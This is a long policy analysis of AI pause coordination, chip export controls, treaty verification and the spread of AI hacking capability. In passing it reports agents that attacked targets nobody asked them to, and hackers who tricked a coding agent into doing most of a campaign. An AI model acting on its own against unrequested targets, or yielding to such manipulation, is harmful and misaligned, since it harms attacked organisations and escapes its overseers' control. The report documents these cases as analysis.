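With b = 0.5 and c = 0.6, two states need a δ of at least 0.20 to sustain the pause, while five states need only 0.05. The pause is easier to sustain with more members because a state that breaks it loses the benefit of restraint by more states.

That result depends on each new member adding another 0.5 to everyone's benefit. Suppose instead that a complete pause is worth a fixed total B to each state, however many take part, so that b = B/n. The threshold becomes

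δ ≥ (nc − B)/((n − 1)B).

With c = 0.6B, it is again 0.20 for two states but rises to 0.50 for five. With five states, each still bears the full loss from pausing, but its pause removes only a fifth of the danger instead of half.

The version with a fixed total probably fits AI better. Avoiding a catastrophe is worth the same to a country whether two states or ten must cooperate to avoid it. Chip production also limits frontier training, so five states may divide roughly the same number of chips that two would have used, and each would account for less of the danger. The first version would fit better if every newcomer built a large additional programme with its own risk of an accident.

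The second version also assumes that the cost c doesn't fall when a state has a smaller share of the chips. If c shrank in proportion, the threshold for five states would drop back to 0.05. Part of c would shrink, since a smaller programme earns less. But the main part for a government may be the fear that a rival will secretly continue, and having fewer chips doesn't reduce that fear.

In both versions, a state that resumes training still benefits for a while from the others' restraint. If one state's training could destroy the whole benefit of the pause at once, no state that valued the pause more than what it gave up by pausing would want to leave. A breach would then come from mistrust or misjudgement, and the unilateralist's formula would describe the danger better than this one.

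Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, studied restraint in more detail, with two firms that continually adjust how fast they develop AI. Safety knowledge improves at a steady rate, and the danger begins when the best model gets ahead of it. "Pacing" means advancing only as fast as safety knowledge does. When the danger from racing is low, the firms cannot sustain pacing permanently, because either would gain by racing ahead. When the danger is high, pacing is stable and unrestrained racing is not. At intermediate levels of danger, both are stable, so the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

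In that middle range, the threat to race forever after any breach can deter both firms from cheating. But if each firm sees the other's progress only after a delay, a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds, and pacing may fail once the delay passes a certain length. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, a 2026 paper that models one frontrunner and one laggard, also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

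Neither paper tests what happens when a third state joins. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the two-player assumption standard for such races but acknowledges that private companies and smaller states may be racing too. The formal evidence on how the number of competitors affects danger comes mainly from models of teams or companies.

### States or firms?

Companies competing within one country are still in a race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) modelled laboratories that each choose how much of their compute to use for making AI more capable. A laboratory that moves faster has a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but all the laboratories share the risk of catastrophe.

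Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe with three laboratories, a figure he took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He then changed the number of laboratories and kept his other assumptions, which gave 53% for two and 81% for four. The estimate rises because a laboratory in a larger field can win the prize from more rivals and counts a smaller share of the total danger as its own.

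Those results assume that adding laboratories does not change the total danger unless it changes their pace. Gan also tried a version in which each laboratory adds a fixed amount of danger. Individual laboratories may then slow down as others join, but the total risk still rose with each addition, from one laboratory up to five. In both versions, a new laboratory brings its own compute. Chip controls may work differently, because a chip that Nvidia cannot sell to a Chinese company may go to an additional American company. The number of states in the race could then fall while the number of companies stays the same.

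In Gan's model, the number of competitors matters less when none of them can get ahead. If every laboratory published its discoveries immediately, racing would bring no advantage, and the laboratories would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. In practice, laboratories publish late and incompletely. Their publications also reach foreign rivals, which the model leaves out.

The number of companies also affects how long a pause lasts. If two states each have four frontier developers, eight organisations could break it. If each had an independent 5% chance of doing so in a year, the chance of at least one breach would be 33.7%, compared with 9.8% for two states that fully controlled their companies.

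A government can make its country's companies count as one competitor by holding them all to the same rule. Voluntary restraint by one company achieves much less. When one of Gan's three laboratories almost stops capability research, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. When a rule holds all three to the same low level of research, the risk falls to 6%.

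## Would fewer states make a pause easier to agree and check?

Since 2025, several groups have proposed ways to make a rule that binds every laboratory, to check compliance with it, or both. Their plans differ in who must sign, what inspectors would examine, and what would happen to states that refuse to join.

### Four proposals

The least demanding proposal is a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for controlling the speed of automated AI development. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported signatures from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the letter, and the number of signatures later reached 1,386.

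The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* want the option of slowing down but don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Only the US government has to agree, inspectors would have nothing to check at this stage, and holdouts would face no penalty. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, commented that the idea works only if countries do it internationally, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

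Amodei went further in September. Two things had changed his mind about speed. AI systems had begun to accelerate the building of their successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed pacing, an agreed limit on the speed of capability gains, in three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators roughly the access an employee has, much as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. The evaluators check that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they report incidents.
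2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Governments would have to help, because some forms of coordination between rivals are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can and with attention to the problem of checking compliance.

A single company can take the first step, and Anthropic has. The second step needs several democratic governments, and the third needs China. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably, but objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and that the industry should not police itself. Evaluators also have to be credible to whoever relies on them. Congress may accept a Californian non-profit's findings about an American laboratory, but Beijing has little reason to trust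 them.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how to enforce a pause. Its "Compute Pause Button" would build limits into the chips. A chip might stop after a set number of operations, or need a new licence to keep running. Registries would track chips from factory to owner, sellers would have to identify their customers, and governments would use export controls and production quotas to limit supply. One threshold the paper discusses is a cluster speed of 10²⁰ operations a second, about 100,000 H100s at full speed.

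Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global regime but acknowledge that the political will for one may not exist. A limit built into a chip, however, restricts its owner even if the owner's government has not signed an agreement. The most important signatories would therefore be the states where companies design and make chips. The limit would not cover chips already in use unless someone modified them.

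The most complete text comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit whose leaders expect superintelligence built with anything like current methods to cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty with these terms:

- The United States and China form an executive council that acts by consensus, and each can veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. Other states join the treaty, and the council can admit more members.
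- Members ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. That is slightly below what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and less than 1% of a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶.
- A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Further training of models that existed before the treaty may not exceed 10²³ operations.
- Within 120 days, members move every cluster larger than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared facilities. They update their registers at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips.
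- Holdouts can't buy AI chips or chipmaking machines from members. If one tries to build superintelligence anyway, members can impose sanctions and eventually disrupt the project by other means.

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to sign a pause agreement and every other country to join afterwards, because developers outside the agreement could catch up. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the rule elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up with them in a couple of years.

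That supports part of the safety case. Keeping third countries away from the frontier makes a pact between the two leaders last longer. Having few states make decisions also helps, and Scher and colleagues limit the number that must approve changes so that the treaty can adapt quickly. But they want as many members as possible, and they consider both the United States and China indispensable, while American export controls are designed to hold China back.

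### How the checking grows

If every member insists on checking every other member's reports itself, n states form n(n − 1)/2 pairs that check each other, and a refused visit or an unexplained power bill could start a dispute in any pair.

Not every pair of states has to check each other. MIRI's draft gives the leading role to American and Chinese inspectors. If only those two countries insisted on checking for themselves, an agreement with n members would need checks between only 2n − 3 pairs, those that include at least one of the two. If all members trusted one inspectorate, there would be only n relationships to maintain.

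| States | Everyone checks everyone | Only the US and China check | One trusted inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 10 | 7 | 5 |
| 10 | 45 | 17 | 10 |

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is the closest match to the last column. It monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities and uses over 1,400 cameras, so its members don't each need an inspection force for every other country. The second column grows steeply because the states have no such body. With one, they could avoid much of that growth without reducing the number of members.

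Most of the work of checking a pause depends on the number of chips and buildings. Spreading the same chips across five countries instead of two adds customs systems, courts and governments that might obstruct a visit, but no extra chips to check. The size of each site also matters a great deal. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and think one with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. One country with its chips scattered over thousands of small sites could therefore be harder to inspect than five countries with a few large sites each.

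Small counting errors also matter more as the stock grows. If a register missed 1% of the US output that Feith forecast for 2026, the equivalent of 68,900 B300s would be unaccounted for, which is more than the low estimate of Huawei's total output for the year. Even if each chip worked no faster than an H100, together they could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about ten hours and finish a run of 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks. Anyone cheating would still have to connect the chips and hide their electricity use. But an error of this size could cause an agreement between two states to fail as easily as one among ten, because the two states with the most chips are the hardest to check, and even the smallest useful agreement would have to include both.

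The task also gets harder over time. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would take about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years at that rate, a capability that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 3.7 × 10²², and the same 16 chips could reach it in 27 days.

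Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better training methods as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute, and they would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. This is the weakest part of the plan, because a researcher can come up with a better method without the large buildings or power supplies that inspectors could look for.

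*Building the Pause Button*, by PauseAI, a group that campaigns for an international pause, reviews ten ways to check compliance with a pause. Some don't need the other side's permission, such as taking satellite images of data centres and analysing customs records or unusual payments. Inspecting data centres, chip factories and developers needs the host's consent. Each method has gaps. For example, satellites can miss an underground site, and a country that makes its own chips may leave no customs record. A state that distrusts its rival would want to use several methods at once, including some that need the rival's consent.

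### Counting chips at the factory

Recording chips as they leave a factory is far easier than finding them later. Scher and colleagues report that most AI chips are made with versions of one TSMC process, probably at only two or three plants. Inspectors at those plants could record each chip and track it to a declared data centre.

These measures work no matter who buys the chips. An inspector in Taiwan can record a chip bound for Brazil as easily as one bound for Texas, and a limit built into the hardware stays with the chip. Supporters of the safety case sometimes fail to distinguish concentrated production from concentrated ownership. Concentrated production helps any pause, even one in which forty countries own large clusters. Concentrating ownership reduces the number of governments that have to cooperate, but this helps less if they can share an inspectorate.

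Production is also less concentrated than it was. PauseAI notes that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, has learned to make fairly advanced chips without extreme ultraviolet machines, though with low yields. Inspectors at TSMC would not see those chips, so a pause would require China to open its own factories to inspectors. If export controls push China to build more factories, they reduce the concentration that would make a pause easier to check.

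Taiwan is a diplomatic problem because Beijing claims it and most of the factories are there. Scher and colleagues suggest copying Taiwan's arrangement for nuclear inspections. Taiwan isn't a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the IAEA.

### What restraint by one company has bought

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if safety work has not progressed enough. No particular incident prompted it, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Amodei called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months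 ahead of Chinese ones.

The six-week delay appears to postpone dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gave the AI Futures Project's median estimate of two to three days, or 5% to 7% of the delay, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. Anthropic postponed one training run but continued its research, so it can apply most of what it learns in the meantime to that run.

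Anthropic's second promise, which may matter more, is to wait 14 days, as an experiment, after training each new frontier model before using it to research better ones. Lifland estimates that if this continued the whole time AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of AI research by about two months and that of white-collar work by three and a half to five months.

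Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the delay to superintelligence (ASI), and got 126 days from a 60-day wait and 37 from a 14-day wait. The delay is limited because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. These figures don't independently confirm Lifland's, since both depend on the same model, and Lifland describes his figures as highly uncertain. Still, the estimates would have to be badly wrong for any of these measures to produce the extra year or two that Amodei said could greatly reduce the risk. The mathematical statistician Häggström (2026) objected sharply to such half-measures in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, comparing the proposal to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 kilometres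 an hour to 85.

The delay doesn't seem to have hurt Anthropic much so far. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, though they had been trading for only eleven days and could have risen for other reasons. If restraint this mild does a company little harm, its willingness to accept it is weak evidence about whether a government would accept a pause that lasted years.

### Do the controls give Washington leverage?

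Supporters of export controls often say the controls would help bring China to an agreement. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (April 2026) disputes the assumption behind this, that whoever controls the chips controls the pace of AI. Smugglers get around the rules, and developers such as DeepSeek have learned to do more with less computing power. A country can also gain a great deal by using adequate models widely, even without the best ones.

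Chatham House also criticized Washington for changing its policy. The Trump administration scrapped the AI Diffusion Rule and allowed sales of the H200 with a 25% tariff, while members of Congress pushed for tighter controls. Allies that make chips and chipmaking machines can't plan around these changes. Arguably, negotiators in Beijing also can't tell whether an American promise about chips will still hold in a year.

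Defenders of the controls reply that even leaky controls preserve an advantage. They say easing the controls would give up that advantage without getting anything in return, because Washington can't offer chips in a negotiation if it has already sold them. Anthropic argues that the United States and its allies already have a large lead in compute and mostly need to avoid squandering it. Chhabra told senators that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

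Chatham House shows that the leverage has limits, but Chinese developers still complain of a chip shortage, so China would presumably value an end to it. The disagreement about timing matters more. If better methods and domestic chips are making American hardware less valuable to China, Washington should trade away its controls soon. If the gap in compute will widen, as Anthropic expects, waiting could improve Washington's bargaining position.

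Either way, leverage requires Washington to be willing to trade. China would gain from joining a pause if

B + R − L > V,

where B is the value to China of a safer world, R is what it receives for joining, L is the cost of staying behind for as long as the pause lasts, and V is what it expects to gain by carrying on instead. Export controls lower V, because China can achieve less on its own. But if a pause freezes both countries where they are, controls also raise L, because they put China further behind when it starts. And an offer to lift the controls adds to R only if Washington would really lift them.

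Amodei would keep the controls even while seeking China's cooperation, so the chips would add nothing to R under his plan. The controls would then work only if they lowered V by more than they raised L. Other concessions, such as shared safety research or relief from unrelated tariffs, could add to R instead.

The record since October 2022 can't settle the question. Four years of controls have not produced an agreement to limit AI capabilities, and the progress Amodei applauded in November 2026 was only a step towards a hotline for reporting incidents. This would be strong evidence against the leverage claim if Washington had spent those years offering to relax the controls in return for limits, but American supporters of the controls have mostly defended them as a way to stay ahead.

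### Consent, or a lead that makes it unnecessary

A pause needs China's consent, and the controls aim to give the United States a lead large enough to slow down without that consent. Whether a lead would be enough depends on how long the slowdown must last. Amodei hopes for a year or two, Lifland thinks many years are necessary, and Scher and colleagues are prepared for decades. Amodei puts the current lead at six to twelve months at most. The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 would cover the shortest of these slowdowns, but only if the United States used nearly all of it for safety.

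*America First*, a 2026 newsletter essay, questions whether China could overtake the United States if the United States slowed down alone. Some people who warn about Chinese competition also believe that Chinese progress depends heavily on American work.

AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American companies would also slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on.

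Suppose the American lead is nine months. If Chinese progress fell to half its usual speed whenever American progress stopped, the lead would last eighteen months. For the lead to last ten years, Chinese progress would have to fall to 7.5% of its usual speed. A slowdown by one country could plausibly cover Amodei's year or two, but is unlikely to cover the longer periods that Lifland and MIRI have in mind.

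Lifland would seek China's agreement before putting pressure on it. He wants American developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, and their government then to try very hard for a deal. He would resume research only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing, while taking steps to slow China down. Amodei would apply pressure from the start. In the essay announcing the delay, he backed three chip-control bills, as Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, and called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". A week later, EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers* (2026) reported that he would consider a temporary halt if other major countries joined, but doubted that it would last.

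MIRI's draft treaty treats export controls differently, applying them to states that haven't joined, and China is a founding member. Members can normally sell one another chips if the treaty's technical body tracks them, so China would gain legal access to American hardware by signing. Scher and colleagues admit that this gives up the American lead. That is a reason to reject the treaty for someone who supports controls because democracies must stay ahead, but someone who supports them because a smaller group of competitors could slow down together may find the loss acceptable.

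Some of the technology would serve either policy. One of the three bills, the Chip Security Act, would make companies verify that their AI chips stay in authorized places. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that verification tools could let the two countries slow down without trusting each other. Washington could use location checks to see whether a chip has reached China and, if it agreed to share the results, Beijing could use them to see where American chips are.

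## Do chip controls keep dangerous capabilities from spreading?

The non-proliferation argument rests only on the claim that a government or group without much compute can't get dangerous AI, so it doesn't require China's agreement. Chip controls might stop a state from training frontier models, delay it, or permanently deny it a particular capability, such as hacking computer networks without human help. The record so far supports only delay. China trains models within a year of the frontier, and by summer 2026 anyone could download models with some of the hacking skills that only the best American models had early that year.

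### How far behind Chinese models are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests of AI models into one index. American companies have made every leading model on that index since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, got a similar figure when it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, using a method in which the chance of a correct answer depends on the difference between the two. V4 Pro's estimated ability matched that of GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

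V4 looked only two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose. On GPQA-Diamond, a public science test, V4 scored 90% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96%. On PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other languages, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Scores on older public tests bunch together near the top. This may be why Stanford's AI Index put the gap between the best American and Chinese models at just 2.7%, as Caixin Global (2026) reported in April.

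By early December the gap looked wider. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best Chinese model, scored 47 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, according to 祁 (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?"). But the same Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world until Artificial Analysis introduced harder tests in late October, when it fell to twelfth. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warned against using one set of tests to track the gap over the years, because every benchmark is a product of its era. In late November Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months, still within the range that Epoch AI found.

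It is hard to tell how much of this delay the controls cause, since American companies also started earlier and raised more money. Chinese developers certainly have less hardware. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire estimated that selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until at least 2028. If that is roughly right, the controls withhold a great deal of compute, even with the leaks.

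### Diverted and rented chips

Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimate that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. If each chip uses about 2 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is 750,000 chips. Even if each had only a quarter of the computing power of a B300, their combined computing power would exceed the highest forecast for Huawei's 2026 output.

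Some of the evidence comes from public trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. Much of the difference arises because Taiwan records where a shipment goes first, while China records where the goods were made. A Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia is therefore counted as trade between Taiwan and China only in the Chinese figures. The mismatch shows that servers take indirect routes, but not necessarily that they are smuggled, since many servers are legal to sell to China.

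Nanos and colleagues use prices to tell AI servers from ordinary ones. The Indonesian and Malaysian shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for ordinary servers. They value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 a server and eight chips in each, that would be 220,000 chips, or about 0.44 gigawatts. Most of the 1.5-gigawatt estimate must therefore rest on other evidence, such as shipments in earlier years, SemiAnalysis's private sources, and re-exports from the United States, which Nanos and colleagues believe are the largest source. SemiAnalysis sells this kind of data, so it benefits from a striking number. But Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch AI also found signs of smuggling in trade data, worth $3 billion through Malaysia alone.

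Some of China's "domestic" chips also used foreign-made silicon. SemiAnalysis found that Huawei had obtained more than 2.9 million pieces of processor silicon from TSMC in violation of the controls. Without that silicon, Huawei would have made far fewer AI chips in 2024 and 2025.

These figures exclude rented compute, which Chinese companies could use legally in most of the world until November 2026. How much they rented is uncertain, but the reaction to the new rule suggests that it mattered. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for such projects.

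### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, so it requires access to another developer's finished model. Chip controls don't restrict that access. Distillation also spares a developer much of the trial and error that went into building the stronger model.

Public evidence about who has distilled frontier models is thin. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* covered an accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's models. But something has reduced the compute needed to catch up. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, and that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5, released the following January. The two models score about the same on Epoch's index, so Moonshot caught up with GPT-5 in under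 six months using about an eleventh of the compute.

If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, as in the estimate CNAS cited, time accounts for a factor of only about 1.6. Distillation, published research and good engineering would have to account for the remaining factor of seven, unless the estimates are wrong, and Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 figure speculative.

A developer that uses distillation will find it hard to overtake the model it copies, and will get few examples of attack code from a model that refuses to write it. American companies are also trying to prevent distillation. 祁 argues that this will force Chinese developers to depend more on their own compute, data and training methods. Chip controls would then cause a longer delay than they do now.

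A government can also use an American model without copying it, which no limit on Chinese training would prevent. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the hackers had tricked Anthropic's coding agent into doing an estimated 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

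### Open weights and the test of Kimi K3

Open-weight release is the largest weakness in the non-proliferation argument, because it removes the need to train a model. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters, stored at four bits each, take up 1.4 terabytes, about the memory of ten H200s. Two servers can therefore run it, while training a frontier model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Some open models run on a single consumer graphics chip, and in 2025 Epoch AI found that the best of these were a year or less behind the frontier.

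Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban customers and fix weak safeguards. A developer can do none of this once people have copied the weights, and users can easily remove a model's training to refuse harmful requests. American companies publish weights too, including OpenAI, which released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, compared open and closed models on 70 hacking tasks and on simulated attacks against whole networks. Two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, did about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. Running DeepSeek V4 Pro through one long simulated attack cost about $1.19, compared with $85 for a comparable Anthropic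 model.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and said it would publish the weights within two weeks. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared a week after the release. The two institutes ran two tests:

- ExploitBench gives a model 41 recent flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measures how far it gets towards a working attack.
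- "The Last Ones" is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Result | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|
| V8 flaws turned into full control of the program | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network attack | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Network attacks completed | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 |

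Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models but clearly ahead of GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open model, which reached step 11 on average. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% overall and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3's safeguards stopped none of its attack attempts.

UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. Because of the way Moonshot hosted the model, they ran only some of their usual tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. The simulated network had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route through it that was built in deliberately. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%.

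The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. An ordinary criminal would face those safeguards on a closed model but not on Kimi K3, so the practical gap for that person is smaller than it appears in the table. In July, open models could carry out a complete attack on a small, badly defended network but still could not perform the hardest skill on the test.

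### Why access spreads while the leaders stay ahead

A dangerous capability can spread even if the leaders never lose their lead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained this with a simple model. A developer spends i dollars on training. Hardware turns the money into f_h(i) operations, and algorithms turn those operations into performance:

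p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time. This creates an "access effect", in which a given level of performance gets cheaper and more people can reach it. It also creates a "performance effect", in which a given budget buys more performance, so the biggest spenders reach new capabilities first. For example, training a program to recognize images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. By then, the leading developers had moved on to much harder problems.

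The cost of running models has also fallen quickly. In *The plunging price of thought*, Roodman (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) give an example in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA-Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model did as well for about 0.04 cents a question.

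Suppose one attempt at a difficult cyberattack costs $100,000 in computing today, and that the cost keeps falling 13-fold a year:

| December | Cost of the same attempt | What a $100,000 budget is worth at 2026 prices |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 2027 | $7,700 | $1.3 million |
| 2028 | $590 | $16.9 million |
| 2029 | $46 | $220 million |

The middle column shows the access effect. A gang with $5,000 could afford an attempt after 14 months, and a hobbyist with $50 could after about three years. The last column shows the performance effect. A state that still spends $100,000 could by then afford attacks that nobody would have paid for in 2026.

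A control that makes compute k times as expensive for a buyer delays that buyer by ln k / ln 13 years. Doubling the price adds a delay of about three months, and a tenfold increase adds about eleven months. To keep a capability out of reach permanently, the control would have to raise the price another 13-fold every year.

These delays apply to running an existing model, which is all an attacker with downloaded weights has to do. The compute needed to train a model of a given capability falls more slowly. If it falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assumed, a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would be about two years behind without help from other people's models. Chinese developers are much closer than that, partly because they have such help.

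The 13-fold figure may not suit every purpose. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that the quality-adjusted market price of AI roughly halved each year, but that the price per completed task stopped falling because newer models generate much more text as they reason. At Zhu's quality-adjusted rate, a tenfold price increase would delay a buyer by about three years instead of eleven months. Roodman looked for the cheapest way to reach a given benchmark score, as an attacker would, but his benchmarks cover mathematics, science and games, not hacking.

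Some dangerous tools need little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ operations to train. One H100 could do that in about three days. They warn that similar biological design tools could help someone develop a weapon, and no plausible limit on large clusters would affect these tools.

### Do strict controls make sense only if superintelligence is near?

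If chip controls only delay the spread of dangerous capabilities, their value depends on what happens during the delay. In February, Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) argued that a short delay for China might give the United States a permanent advantage if AI far better than humans at every mental task were a few years away and only the best American chips could produce it. But the article argued that progress seemed to have "hit a wall" and that leading models were becoming interchangeable. In that case, strict controls would shut American companies out of the world's largest chip market for little gain. Zhipu, the Chinese company behind GLM-5, had already built a capable coding model entirely on domestic chips.

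The article's claim about a wall was wrong. Claude Opus 4.6, released three weeks before the article, scored 999 on CAISI's scale, and GPT-5.5, released eight weeks after it, scored 1,260. Every 200 points on that scale triples the odds of solving a given task, so the odds more than quadrupled in eleven weeks. In April, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview also showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that Britain's AI Security Institute had seen since it began testing in 2023.

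A delay of a given length is more valuable when progress is faster. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro, so its odds of solving a given task were more than twelve times as high. If progress had stalled, an eight-month lag would have meant little difference in ability.

That doesn't show that superintelligence is close. Epoch AI reported in November that none of six leading models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, did Epoch's own work tasks as well as it expects an employee to. But Brookings tied the case for strict controls too closely to superintelligence. A model that can break into hospitals and banks is a reason to want a few months' warning, even if it is worse than people at most other things. Zhipu's chips support a better objection, because they suggest that the delay will shorten as Chinese hardware improves.

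### What defenders can do with the time

Defenders can use the months before a capability spreads to find and fix the weaknesses it would exploit. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found critical flaws in every major operating system and browser. If the makers of that software get access to the model first, they can fix the flaws before a downloadable model can find them. Pilz and colleagues also want leading developers to test for dangerous capabilities early and share the results with governments, because nobody can prepare for a danger that a developer hasn't noticed or reported.

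More chips help defenders even when the attackers' model is nearly as good, because defenders can run more copies of their own model, check more code and watch more networks. Chip controls limit how many copies an adversary can run, so defenders keep this advantage even after the weights of an equally good model become public.

A seven-month lead helps much less if organisations don't install security fixes in that time. A hospital that takes a year to update its systems, for example, gains little from it. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. The AI-assisted attacks seen so far have mostly exploited old weaknesses, such as unpatched software and default passwords.

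Biological threats may be even harder to defend against. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxin that someone designed with a weaker model. The stockpiling that Hendrycks and colleagues suggest would help, but governments would have to start it before they knew which threat they would face.

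## Do allied states govern frontier AI more safely?

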